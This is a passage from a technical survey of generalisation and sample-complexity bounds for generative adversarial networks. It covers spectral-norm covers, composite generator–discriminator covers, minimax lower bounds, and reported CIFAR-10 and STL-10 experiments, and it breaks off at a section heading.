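| Layers | $S$ | Extra data, $S$ outside the logarithm | Extra data, bounded outputs |
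|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.7 times | 1.06 times |
| 20 | 6.7 | 45 times | 1.11 times |
| 50 | 117 | 13,800 times | 1.26 times |
| 100 | 13,800 | 190 million times | 1.50 times |

Long and Sedghi use the same effect for convolutional classifiers with a bounded loss. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also has a bound that grows with the square root of the parameter count and the logarithm of the product of Lipschitz constants. For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reduces the dependence on depth from $C^LL^{3/2}$ to $\sqrt L$ when only spectral norms are constrained. The classical norm-based bounds, by contrast, all grow at least in proportion to the product of the spectral norms, according to *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026).

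For a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator has unbounded outputs, the factor $S$ does belong outside the logarithm. But with ReLU activations this factor only rescales the outputs, because raising the limit on each layer's spectral norm from 1 to $1+c$ gives the same set of networks with their outputs multiplied by $(1+c)^L$. The distance grows by the same factor, so the amount of data needed for a given relative accuracy stays the same.

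Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove that some size dependence is unavoidable if one bounds only the spectral norms. The Rademacher complexity can then be at least of order $S\sqrt{w/n}$. For networks with more than one layer, their example needs an activation that doesn't act on each neuron separately. This lower bound is far below Theorem 3.2, which has $w\sqrt L$ in place of $\sqrt w$.

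### How a parameter cover overcounts

The cover in Theorem 3.2 counts weight settings, and different settings can give the same function. Consider the network $x\mapsto abx$ with $|a|,|b|\le1$ and inputs between 0 and 1. It has two layers of width 1, and the telescoping inequality becomes

$$|abx-a'b'x|\le|a-a'|+|b-b'| .$$

A cover of radius 0.1 requires each parameter to be within 0.05 of a grid point. The interval from −1 to 1 needs 20 such points (−0.95, −0.85 and so on up to 0.95), so the product cover has $20\times20=400$ elements.

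But the network computes only the functions $x\mapsto cx$ with $|c|\le1$, the earlier toy class, for which 10 functions are enough at this radius. Many of the 400 elements are duplicates, because exchanging $a$ and $b$ or changing both signs leaves the product unchanged. Only 104 are distinct, and most of those are closer together than the radius requires.

Extra depth makes the overcounting much worse. The network $x\mapsto a_1a_2\cdots a_{10}x$ still computes only functions of the form $cx$, but its product cover has $100^{10}=10^{20}$ elements, and the logarithm of the count rises from 2.3 to 46. Golowich and colleagues discuss a similar class, in which a single ReLU neuron feeds a long chain of other single neurons. This class computes the same functions at every depth, so they argue that a satisfactory bound for it should not depend on depth.

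The toy network is an extreme case because all but one of its parameters are redundant. In a wide ReLU network, one can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the function. This makes about one parameter per hidden neuron redundant, or about 1% of the weights at width 100. Reordering the neurons adds similarly little redundancy. A layer of 100 neurons has $100!$ orderings, and the logarithm of this number is 364, while the logarithm of the size of that layer's cover is about 46,000 for five layers with $S=1$ and $r=0.1$.

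These symmetries therefore explain little of the cover's size in wide networks. The telescoping inequality may account for more of it, because it allows for the worst case, in which every later layer stretches an error by the maximum factor, whereas a typical error is stretched less.

### Comparison with the norm-based cover

The norm-based cover of Bartlett and colleagues replaces the number of weights with a quantity computed from the ratios $b_i/s_i$, where $b_i$ bounds the (2,1) norm of layer $i$. If this ratio is $\rho$ in every layer, the gap is of order $S\sqrt{\rho^2L^3/n}$, up to logarithms. Theorem 3.2 gives $S\sqrt{w^2L/n}$, so the norm-based gap is smaller only when $\rho$ is below about $w/L$.

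*On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control* gives two different rates for the norm-based argument. The rate in a remark after the theorem is $\sqrt{w^2L^3/n}$, which corresponds to $\rho=w$. The rate in the appendix is $\sqrt{wL^3/n}$, which would require $\rho$ to be at most about $\sqrt w$.

The remark is right if only the spectral norms are bounded, because $\rho$ equals $w$ for square matrices that preserve all lengths. Long and Sedghi use such matrices, with all entries $\pm1/\sqrt w$, to compare their bound with the norm-based one.

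The smaller rate needs an extra assumption about the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Bartlett and colleagues note that the (2,1) norm is at most $\sqrt w$ times the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is in turn at most $\sqrt w$ times the spectral norm, which gives the factor $w$. The appendix's rate would follow if the Frobenius norm were at most a constant times the spectral norm, which means that only a few singular values are large.

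The error matters because the appendix then takes the better of the two results and states a combined bound of order

$$S\sqrt{\frac{wL\,\min(w,L^2)\,\log(\sqrt{wn}\,LS)}{n}} .$$

For a network of width 512 with 7 layers, $L^2=49$ is smaller than $w$, so the combined bound would be about 3.2 times smaller than the one in Theorem 3.2. With the correct rate, the choice is between $w^2L$ and $w^2L^3$. The first is never larger, so the combined bound is the same as the bound in Theorem 3.2.

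### What the normalisation controls in a convolutional network

The theorem covers fully connected layers, but image discriminators are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, the kernel, to every patch of the image. Miyato and colleagues arrange the kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel and divide by that matrix's spectral norm. Jiang and colleagues treat convolutions in the same way. The convolution is a much larger linear map on whole images, and its spectral norm can differ from that of the kernel matrix.

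For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel with all nine weights equal to ⅓ has length 1 as a row vector, so the normalisation does not change it. Applied to an image of constant brightness, it multiplies every pixel away from the edges by 3. This is the largest factor possible for a 3 × 3 kernel after this normalisation, because each pixel belongs to at most nine patches. For a 4 × 4 kernel that moves two pixels at a time, the limit is 2.

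The discriminator in the main experiments has four convolutional layers of the first kind and three of the second. The product of its spectral norms can therefore be up to $3^4\times2^3=648$, even if the kernels are perfectly normalised. The product may be far below this limit in the trained networks, but the procedure doesn't enforce the condition under which the theorem's factor $S$ is at most $B$.

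A proof designed for convolutions gives a bound that depends on fewer parameters. Long and Sedghi apply the telescoping argument to the true spectral norms of the convolutions and count only kernel weights. A 3 × 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 kernel weights, while the equivalent fully connected layer on a 32 × 32 image has width 65,536 and about 4.3 billion weights.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

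To control more than the largest singular value, Jiang and colleagues write each weight matrix as $W=UEV^\top$, where $E$ is diagonal. A penalty keeps the columns of $U$ and $V$ close to perpendicular unit vectors, so the entries of $E$ are nearly the singular values of $W$, and training can limit or penalise them directly. They compare several ways of doing this:

- Exact spectral normalisation divides $E$ by its largest entry.
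- The spectral constraint moves every singular value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range.
- The Lipschitz regulariser penalises the product of the layers' largest singular values when it exceeds 1.
- The divergence regulariser pulls the singular values towards a chosen, slowly decreasing curve.
- The D-optimal regulariser penalises small singular values through their logarithms.

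The baselines are spectral normalisation by power iteration; orthogonal regularisation, which pushes all singular values to 1; and WGAN-GP, which penalises the discriminator's gradient but does not constrain the spectral norms.

They trained convolutional GANs for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 steps on STL-10, a more varied collection of pictures, with ten runs per method. The table gives the Inception score (higher is better) and the Fréchet inception distance, or FID (lower is better). Both are standard measures computed with a pretrained image classifier called Inception.

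| Method | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | Inception score, STL-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 6.72 | 8.42 | 39.0 | 54.1 |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 7.31 | 8.77 | 25.7 | 44.5 |
| Spectral normalisation, power iteration | 7.39 | 8.83 | 24.7 | 45.5 |
| Spectral normalisation, exact | 7.35 | 8.69 | 25.2 | 44.8 |
| Spectral constraint | 7.43 | 8.97 | 24.8 | 44.0 |
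| Lipschitz regulariser | 7.43 | 8.99 | 24.1 | 45.3 |
| Constraint and divergence regulariser | 7.44 | 9.21 | 24.3 | 41.9 |
| Exact normalisation and D-optimal regulariser | 7.48 | 9.25 | 23.0 | 40.5 |
| Real images | 11.24 | 26.08 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

With residual networks, adding the D-optimal regulariser raised the STL-10 Inception score from 9.15 to 9.65 compared with power iteration, but lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 8.21 to 8.06.

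Theorem 3.2 can't account for the differences among the methods that control spectral norms. Its bound depends on the architecture, the sample size and $S$. These methods all aim to keep either each layer's spectral norm or the product of these norms close to 1, so they have practically the same bound on a given data set. Yet their Inception scores on STL-10 range from 8.69 to 9.25, a difference of about seven standard deviations.

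Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to the smaller singular values. The singular values decay slowly from largest to smallest with power iteration, decay faster with exact normalisation and do not decay with orthogonal regularisation. Power iteration scored best of the three, but its margin over orthogonal regularisation is only 0.06, with standard deviations of 0.07. The preprint also reports that the spectral constraint and the Lipschitz regulariser leave almost no decay, and both scored higher than power iteration. The clearest support for the explanation comes from the two regularisers designed to produce slow decay, which have the best scores on STL-10 by both measures.

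The norm-based bound would instead tend to favour faster decay of the singular values, which would make it smaller. With the divergence regulariser on CIFAR-10, the singular values in every layer lay between about 0.78 and 1, with a mean near 0.94. A $w \times w$ matrix with such values and rows of similar length has a (2,1) norm of about $0.95\,w$, almost the maximum for its spectral norm. The singular values decay faster under exact normalisation, but it had the lowest Inception score on STL-10 among the methods that control spectral norms.

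Neither measure tests the theorem, because both assess image quality and variety rather than the excess distance. The Inception score is the exponential of the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's prediction for each generated image and its average prediction over all of them. It is high when individual images are easy to classify and the whole set covers many classes. It uses no real images, so a generator that returned random training images would score about as well as real data. FID uses real images, but it compares only the means and covariances of classifier features. Both measures also depend on the approximation and optimisation errors, which the theorem doesn't bound.

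Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, also explain spectral normalisation, but without involving generalisation. They prove that if all spectral norms are at most 1, the gradient of a ReLU discriminator's output with respect to all its weights has length at most $\sqrt L\,\|x\|$. This bound is the telescoping inequality for very small weight changes. In a GAN trained on handwritten digits, some layers had extremely large gradients throughout training without normalisation, while with it the gradients in all layers stayed within the bound.

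Lin and colleagues also compared the usual method with a strict version that divides by the convolution's true spectral norm. The strict version enforces the theorem's condition, but it did worse without additional tuning. They attribute this to gradients that become too small. The usual method, which normalises the rearranged kernel, keeps the weights at about the size that a well-known initialisation rule recommends. They don't think gradient control is the only reason the method succeeds.

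## Ji, Zhou and Liang (2021): adding the generator, and a lower bound

Zhang et al. and Jiang et al. assume exact means over the generator's output, so their bounds don't depend on the size of the generator class. Ji, Zhou and Liang (2021), in *Understanding Estimation and Generalization Error of Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse a generator that trains on a fixed set of $m$ noise samples. Their upper bound on the excess distance depends on the weight norms and depths of both networks. They also prove a lower bound that applies to every method of learning a distribution from $n$ samples, whether or not it uses a GAN.

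### The composite class and its cover

With a fixed noise set, a generator can overfit the noise as well as the data. A very flexible generator could turn the $m$ stored inputs into excellent images and all other inputs into meaningless ones. The training objective would be small, but new samples would be useless. Because the noise is reused, the union bound of Arora and colleagues doesn't apply, and a proof needs a bound that holds for all composite functions $f(g(z))$ at once.

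Combining a cover of the discriminators $f$ with a cover of the generators $g$ gives a cover of this class. Suppose that every discriminator has Lipschitz constant at most $\ell$ in its input. Cover the discriminators with radius $r/2$ and the generators with radius $r/(2\ell)$, where the distance between two generators is the largest distance between their outputs for the same $z$. If $f'$ and $g'$ are the members nearest to $f$ and $g$, then

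$$\begin{aligned}|f(g(z))-f'(g'(z))|&\le|f(g(z))-f(g'(z))|+|f(g'(z))-f'(g'(z))|\\&\le\ell\cdot\frac{r}{2\ell}+\frac r2=r .\end{aligned}$$

Every choice of $f'$ and $g'$ gives one member of the new cover, and therefore

$$N_{\mathcal F\circ\mathcal G}(r)\le N_{\mathcal F}\!\left(\frac r2\right)N_{\mathcal G}\!\left(\frac{r}{2\ell}\right).$$

The discriminators' cover has to be accurate at every point that some generator can reach, and these points may span a much larger region than the data. Steep discriminators also require a finer cover of the generators, because they magnify small differences between the generators' outputs.

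The logarithms of the two covering numbers add, so in a parameter-counting bound the two parameter counts add. Suppose the discriminators have 1,000 parameters and the generators 10,000, with every parameter between −1 and 1. Let $\ell$ and both networks' Lipschitz constants in their parameters be 1, and let discriminator outputs lie in an interval of length 1. With radius 0.005 and 95% confidence, the single-cover bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 on real data with about 330,000 examples. The same guarantee for the composite class requires about 4.1 million noise samples. Raising $\ell$ to 1,000 only about doubles that number, since $\ell$ appears inside a logarithm.

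*Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* avoids $\ell$ by treating the composition as a single network and bounding the entropy integral in terms of that network's pseudo-dimension, which doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

### A bound from Frobenius norms

Ji and colleagues don't use a cover. They write the composition as one deep network,

$$f(g(z))=W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1V_{L_G}\,\sigma(V_{L_G-1}\cdots\sigma(V_1z)))\big),$$

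where the $W_i$ are the discriminator's matrices and the $V_i$ the generator's. No activation separates $W_1$ from $V_{L_G}$, so their product counts as one layer, and the combined depth is $L+L_G-1$. The Frobenius norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their Frobenius norms. Composing the networks therefore adds the depths (less one) and multiplies the norm bounds.

Let $\Pi_D$ be the product of the Frobenius norm bounds of the discriminator's layers and $\Pi_G$ the same product for the generator. Data have length at most $B$ and noise vectors length at most $B_z$. For activations with Lipschitz constant 1 that map 0 to 0, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the excess distance is at most

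$$4R_n(\mathcal F)+4R_m(\mathcal F\circ\mathcal G)+2\Pi_D\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{B_z\Pi_G}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

This is the familiar Rademacher bound with a second set of terms for the noise. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum. (The same paper also bounds the generalisation gap of stochastic gradient training, using a stability argument.)

Corollary 1 replaces the complexities by explicit numbers. It requires activations that are positive-homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The ReLU has this property, but the tanh at the end of DCGAN's generator does not. The first two terms then become

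$$\frac{4B\,\Pi_D\sqrt{3L}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{4B_z\,\Pi_D\Pi_G\sqrt{3(L+L_G-1)}}{\sqrt m}.$$

The $\sqrt{3L}$ simplifies $1+\sqrt{2L\log2}$ and is valid from four layers upwards.

The factor $\sqrt L$ comes from a proof by Golowich and colleagues that removes the layers one at a time. With positive-homogeneous activations, the worst matrix at each layer concentrates all its weight in a single neuron, so removing the layer brings out the factor given by its norm bound. Removing the activation costs another factor of 2, because the sum of the outputs with random signs $\sigma_i$ can be large in either direction. Over $L$ layers these factors would multiply to $2^L$. To prevent this, the proof takes an exponential before removing any layers and a logarithm afterwards. For any $\lambda>0$,

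$$\begin{aligned} n\lambda R_n(\mathcal F)&\le\log\left(2^L\,\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\lambda\Pi_D\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\Big)\right)\\&\le L\log2+\lambda\,\Pi_DB\sqrt n+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Pi_D^2B^2n .\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because a sum of $n$ vectors of length at most $B$ with random signs typically has length at most $B\sqrt n$ and rarely exceeds that by much. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives $R_n\le B\,\Pi_D(1+\sqrt{2L\log2})/\sqrt n$, which replaces the factor $2^L$ with one of order $\sqrt L$.

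The norm product can grow with the width and the number of parameters, though neither appears as a separate factor in the bound. A $w\times w$ matrix that preserves all lengths has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt w$. For a discriminator with six such matrices of width 512 and an output vector of length 1, $\Pi_D$ is $512^3$, or about 134 million, even though the discriminator's outputs never exceed $B$. The corresponding factor in the bound of Jiang and colleagues, $w\sqrt L$, is about 1,350. The Frobenius bound is better only if most singular values in most layers are close to zero.

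### Why the noise term is larger

The noise passes through both networks, so its term contains both norm products and the combined depth. Suppose that some data points have length $B$. A generator can produce points that long only if $B_z\Pi_G\ge B$, and the noise term then has the larger constant. To make the two complexity terms equal, one needs

$$m=n\left(\frac{B_z\Pi_G}{B}\right)^2\frac{L+L_G-1}{L}.$$

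With seven layers in each network and $B_z\Pi_G=B$, that is 1.86 noise samples per training example. With $B_z\Pi_G=10B$ it is 186.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the generator needs more samples than the discriminator, and see this as consistent with the observation that discriminators usually converge faster. The connection is loose, because a larger constant in an upper bound need not mean a larger error, and convergence speed depends on the optimisation as well as the number of samples.

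With unlimited fresh noise, the second term disappears and the bound depends only on the discriminators. Similarly, according to *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals*, when $m$ is much larger than $n$, GANs that minimise an f-divergence or a related objective have nearly the same statistical error terms as those that minimise a plain difference of means.

In practice, $m$ is limited when the generator's input is itself data. A conditional GAN can, for example, turn drawings into photographs, but only a limited number of drawings are available for training. Pairing each drawing with many noise vectors doesn't add new drawings. CycleGAN learns to translate between two collections of images, such as photographs and paintings, without matched pairs. Each of its two generators takes images from one collection as input, so $n$ and $m$ are both numbers of real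 images. Ji and colleagues give these two cases as the practical reason for their setting.

### A lower bound for every method

An upper bound leaves open whether some other method could learn the distribution from fewer samples. In 2018, Ji and Liang, in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, had settled much of a related question, which is how accurately anyone can estimate the number $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)$ from $n$ samples of $\mu$ and $m$ of $\nu$. For ReLU discriminators and data in a ball of radius $B$, every estimator has some pair of distributions on which it errs by at least

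$$0.17\,B\,\Pi_D\max\left(\frac1{\sqrt n},\frac1{\sqrt m}\right)$$

with probability at least ¼. Simply computing the distance between the two samples achieves this accuracy up to a constant and a factor of $\sqrt L$. For unbounded distributions with Gaussian-like tails the constant in the lower bound is 0.08, and the upper bound has $\sqrt{L+k}$ in place of $\sqrt L$, up to constants.

The proof uses Le Cam's method, which compares two cases that have different answers but whose samples look almost alike. An estimator that is accurate in the first case will often be wrong in the second.

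The 2021 theorem concerns estimating the distribution itself. Let $\hat\nu$ be the output of any procedure that sees $n$ samples. For ReLU discriminators, some distribution $\mu$ on the ball satisfies

$$\Pr\left(d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\nu)\ge\frac{0.015\,B\,\Pi_D}{\sqrt n}\right)>0.42 .$$

This is a minimax bound, since it concerns the best procedure on the distribution that is worst for it. The proof uses three distributions that place all their probability on two opposite points, $x_1$ and $-x_1$, both of length $B$. They give $x_1$ the probabilities $\frac12$, $\frac12-\epsilon$ and $\frac12-2\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

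A simple discriminator separates the candidates. It has one active neuron per layer, the first neuron points towards $x_1$, and every weight is as large as its norm bound allows. Its output is $B\,\Pi_D$ at $x_1$ and 0 at $-x_1$, so any two candidates are at least $\epsilon B\,\Pi_D$ apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $n$ draws of one of the last two candidates to $n$ draws of the first is at most $4n\epsilon^2$ or $16n\epsilon^2$, depending on the candidate, and neither bound grows with $n$. A procedure that always came within half the separation of the truth would identify which candidate had produced the data, but by Fano's inequality no procedure can do this reliably when these divergences are small.

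### How closely the bounds agree

Both bounds are proportional to $B\,\Pi_D/\sqrt n$ when noise is unlimited and the generator class contains the true distribution. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt L$ and in their constants. For a network of 100 layers, $\sqrt L$ is 10, which takes 100 times as much data to offset, though Ji and colleagues regard the factor as practically constant for networks of about that depth. Ji and Liang note that another bound by Golowich and colleagues has no factor of $\sqrt L$ but decreases more slowly with $n$.

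The constants are further apart. For $L=7$ and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.025$, since the theorem allows a failure probability of $2\delta$), the upper bound is

$$\frac{\big(4\sqrt{21}+2\sqrt{2\log40}\big)B\,\Pi_D}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{23.8\,B\,\Pi_D}{\sqrt n}.$$

The constants 23.8 and 0.015 differ by a factor of about 1,580. The required sample size scales with the square of the constant, so the two theorems together determine it only to within a factor of about 2.5 million.

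Much of this gap comes from the way the lower bound is proved. The proof's constants match base-10 logarithms, although Fano's inequality needs natural ones. The stated result is still true, but a calculation with two candidate distributions gives a stronger one. If they assign probabilities $\frac12+a$ and $\frac12-a$ to $x_1$, with $a=0.82/\sqrt n$, then for large $n$ the best guess at which one produced a sample of $n$ draws is wrong about 5% of the time. Any procedure must therefore err by at least $0.82\,B\,\Pi_D/\sqrt n$ with probability about 5% on one of the two. At this confidence level, the upper bound is about 29 times the new lower bound. Even at the theorem's own probability of 0.42, the same calculation raises the constant from 0.015 to 0.10.

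Ji and colleagues call the trained generator nearly minimax-optimal. A generator that returns random training images also meets this standard, and the upper bound on its neural net distance to the true distribution is half the trained generator's.

The lower bound also implies little about photographs, because it only shows that some distribution is hard, and the one in the proof has just two points. The rate $1/\sqrt n$ probably carries over. If an unknown share of the pictures show cats, the share in a sample of $n$ pictures will be off by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and so will the share in the output of any generator trained on that sample. The factor $B\,\Pi_D$ is less likely to carry over, because it requires data at opposite ends of the ball and a discriminator that uses the whole norm of every layer to separate them. Discriminator scores on real images may vary far less, in which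 case image data could be much easier than the theorem's worst case.

### The experiment with limited noise

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of $m$ with DCGANs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They drew $m$ noise vectors before training and gave the generator a random selection of them at each step. For comparison, they also trained the usual way, with fresh noise at each step.

With $m=100{,}000$, the FID and a variant of the Inception score, averaged over ten runs, followed almost the same curves as with fresh noise. This isn't surprising, because a generator that takes one noise vector per training image uses a million over 20 epochs (passes through the data), so each stored vector recurs only about ten times. Ji and colleagues conclude that $m$ should exceed $n$ for good image quality and variety.

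They also measured a generalisation gap. This is the difference between the trained discriminator's mean scores on real and generated images in the test data, minus the same difference in the training data. The third column of the table below gives the gap minus its value for fresh noise. The last column shows how this excess would fall from its first value if it were proportional to $1/\sqrt m$.

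| Noise samples $m$ | Measured gap | Excess over fresh noise | Expected from $1/\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 50,000 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Fresh noise | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |

The gap falls as $m$ grows, as the theory suggests, but at first it falls much more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$. It then drops by 0.010 between 50,000 and 100,000 samples, where the theory predicts almost no change. The results table has no error bars, and the evaluation used only 2,000 test images, so random variation may explain part of this pattern.

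The experiment also measures generalisation with a single trained discriminator, whereas the theorem's bound covers even the worst discriminator in the class. The measurements therefore support the claim that reusing a small noise set hurts generalisation, but they don't test the size of the bound or its dependence on the norms.

### Later composite covers

CycleGAN has four networks: a generator $g_1$ from the first collection to the second, a generator $g_2$ back again, and a discriminator for each collection. Its training loss adds two neural net distances and a cycle-consistency term, which measures how far an image is from its original after passing through both generators. Sun, Shen and Feng (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into CycleGAN*, therefore have to cover two kinds of composite class: discriminators applied to a generator's output, and the round trips $g_2(g_1(x))$ and $g_1(g_2(y))$.

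They cover each composite class by multiplying grids for the weights and offsets of both networks, so that the parameter counts add, and put the result into Dudley's integral. For networks of width $w$ and depth $L$, with norm bound 1 for the discriminators and $A\ge1$ for the generators, the excess loss is with probability at least $1-12\delta$ of order

$$A\left(\sqrt{\frac{w^2L}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{w^2L}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

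A round trip uses both generators and would contribute $A^2$. The proof avoids this by giving the cycle-consistency term a weight of $1/A$, so the theorem doesn't cover a fixed weight as $A$ grows. Adding images of one kind doesn't reduce the terms for the other, so the smaller collection limits the accuracy. With width 100 and five layers, $w^2L$ is 50,000, and the bound is uninformative unless both collections are considerably larger than this.

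Their covering lemma contains a small error. If each layer can multiply lengths by up to $D$, a network with $J$ layers can multiply them by up to $D^J$, and a composition of two such networks by up to $D^{2J}$. The lemma uses $D^J$ for both. This quantity appears inside a logarithm, so the correction raises the final bound by at most a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

Zhai, Pachman and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way Guidance*, cover three components at once. They study Bayesian inference for simulators, where scientists can generate data from any chosen parameters but can't compute how likely the data are. One of their methods is a GAN whose generator produces plausible parameters for a given observation. An encoder compresses the observation $x$ into a short summary $s(x)$. The generator combines this summary with noise $u$ as $a(u)+C(u)\,s(x)$, and the discriminator sees the full observation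 together with the true or generated parameters.

The discriminator's maximisation is part of the training objective, which makes that objective awkward to analyse directly. Zhai and colleagues include the discriminator in the covered class and use the fact that two maxima over the same set differ by no more than the largest difference between the quantities being maximised. Let $P$ be the number of parameters in the encoder and discriminator, $q$ the dimension of the noise, and $K$ a constant that collects the Lipschitz and size limits. Their joint cover satisfies

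$$\log N(r)\le\left(P+\Big(\frac Kr\Big)^{q}\right)\log\frac Kr .$$

The power of $1/r$ appears because the coefficients $a$ and $C$ can be any Lipschitz functions of the noise within those limits. With $M$ simulated examples and one cover of the best radius, the part of the error due to these functions is of order $M^{-1/(q+2)}$, up to logarithms. If the generator is instead an arbitrary Lipschitz function of the noise and the raw observation, $q$ increases by the number of measurements in the observation. For two noise dimensions and 64 measurements, halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many simulations with a summary and about $3\times10^{20}$ times as many without one.

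In practice the advantage was much smaller. On a Gaussian test problem with 4,096 measurements, the learned summary reduced the GAN's average distance to the exact answer over three runs from 0.037 to 0.022. Zhai and colleagues point out that they compare upper bounds for particular classes, and that a raw-data network with more structure can be less complex than the one assumed in the bound.

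## Wasserstein error when the networks grow with the data

The bounds so far fix the two architectures and mostly measure the error with the discriminators themselves. Other work fixes the measure of error, such as the Wasserstein distance, and lets both networks grow with the number of training samples. *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error then falls to the optimisation error for every distribution on a bounded set, but extremely slowly in high dimension. Later results give faster rates for smooth data near a low-dimensional surface, but often require networks that are impossible to build.

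### The four-term decomposition

Huang and colleagues judge the generator by a class of smooth test functions. Write the smoothness $\gamma$ as $s+a$, with $s$ a whole number and $0<a\le1$. The class contains every function whose partial derivatives of order 0 (the function itself) through $s$ lie between −1 and 1, and whose derivatives of order $s$ change by at most $\|x-y\|^a$ between points $x$ and $y$. Let $d_\gamma$ be the largest difference between a function's means under two distributions, over all functions in this class. For $\gamma=1$ this is the bounded-Lipschitz distance, and on the unit cube the Wasserstein distance is at most $\sqrt k\,d_1$. A larger $\gamma$ admits fewer functions and gives a weaker distance.

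Let $E_{\mathcal F}$ be the largest gap between a test function and its nearest discriminator. Exchanging one for the other changes each of two means by at most $E_{\mathcal F}$, so $d_\gamma\le d_{\mathcal F}+2E_{\mathcal F}$. With exact means over the generator's output, it follows that

$$\begin{aligned} d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\nu)&\le d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+d_\gamma(\hat\mu_n,\hat\nu)\\ &\le d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\hat\nu)+2E_{\mathcal F}\\ &\le d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)+\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\nu)+\varepsilon+2E_{\mathcal F}, \end{aligned}$$

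where $\varepsilon$ is the optimisation error. Passing to the discriminators before using the triangle inequality gives the same result with $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ in place of $d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$, so one may use whichever is smaller. A finite noise set adds twice the sampling error of the composite class, here called $e_m$. The full decomposition is

$$d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\nu)\le\underbrace{\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(\hat\mu_n,\nu)}_{\text{generator}}+\underbrace{2E_{\mathcal F}}_{\text{discriminator}}+\underbrace{\min\{d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n),\,d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\}}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{2e_m}_{\text{noise}}+\varepsilon .$$

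*Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* uses the same split but counts the data and noise terms together as one generalisation error.

The discriminator can be large because the data term is the minimum of $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ and $d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$. The earlier bounds control the first quantity, which can grow with every neuron added to the discriminator. The second involves only the smooth test functions, a class that does not depend on the size of the network. A larger discriminator therefore reduces $E_{\mathcal F}$ without raising the data term above $d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$.

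The size of the fixed class is known. On the unit cube, $\log N(r)$ grows at most like $r^{-k/\gamma}$, and Dudley's integral then gives

$$\mathbb E\,d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\lesssim\begin{cases}n^{-\gamma/k}&\text{if }\gamma<k/2,\\ n^{-1/2}\log n&\text{if }\gamma=k/2,\\ n^{-1/2}&\text{if }\gamma>k/2.\end{cases}$$

For $\gamma=1$ and $k>2$ this is the rate $n^{-1/k}$ found earlier for Lipschitz functions.

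### How large the networks have to be

The generator term measures the distance to the training sample, not to the true distribution, so Huang and colleagues can remove it by using a generator that memorises the sample. As its single noise input varies, a ReLU network's output traces a path of straight segments. The network can stay at each training point for a stretch of inputs with probability $1/n$ and move between points on very short stretches. Making these short stretches shorter brings the output distribution arbitrarily close to the training sample in Wasserstein distance.

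This requires on the order of $n$ weights. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the condition holds for a network with 12 hidden layers of width 21,505, which has about 5 billion weights.

The discriminator has to approximate every test function. Networks whose width times depth is of order $\sqrt n\log^2n$ approximate them to within an error of order $n^{-\gamma/k}$, which matches the data term. At fixed depth, such a discriminator has about $n\log^4n$ parameters, more than the $n$ training samples. A parameter-counting bound of $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, would be useless because it would be about $\log^2n$, or 117 for 50,000 samples, and the distance is at most 2.

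The proof also limits the discriminators' Lipschitz constant, because a very steep discriminator could otherwise distinguish the sample from a generator close to it in Wasserstein distance. The limit can be loose. For $\gamma=1$ and fixed depth, it is of order $n\log^2n$, or about 6 million for CIFAR-10 with the hidden constant set to 1, whereas spectral normalisation is meant to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1.

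Jiao and colleagues describe a version that limits the discriminator's weight norms instead of its size. A norm bound of order $n^{(k+1)/k}$ gives the same rate for arbitrarily wide networks if the means over the generator's output are exact.

### Pseudo-dimension and the noise sample

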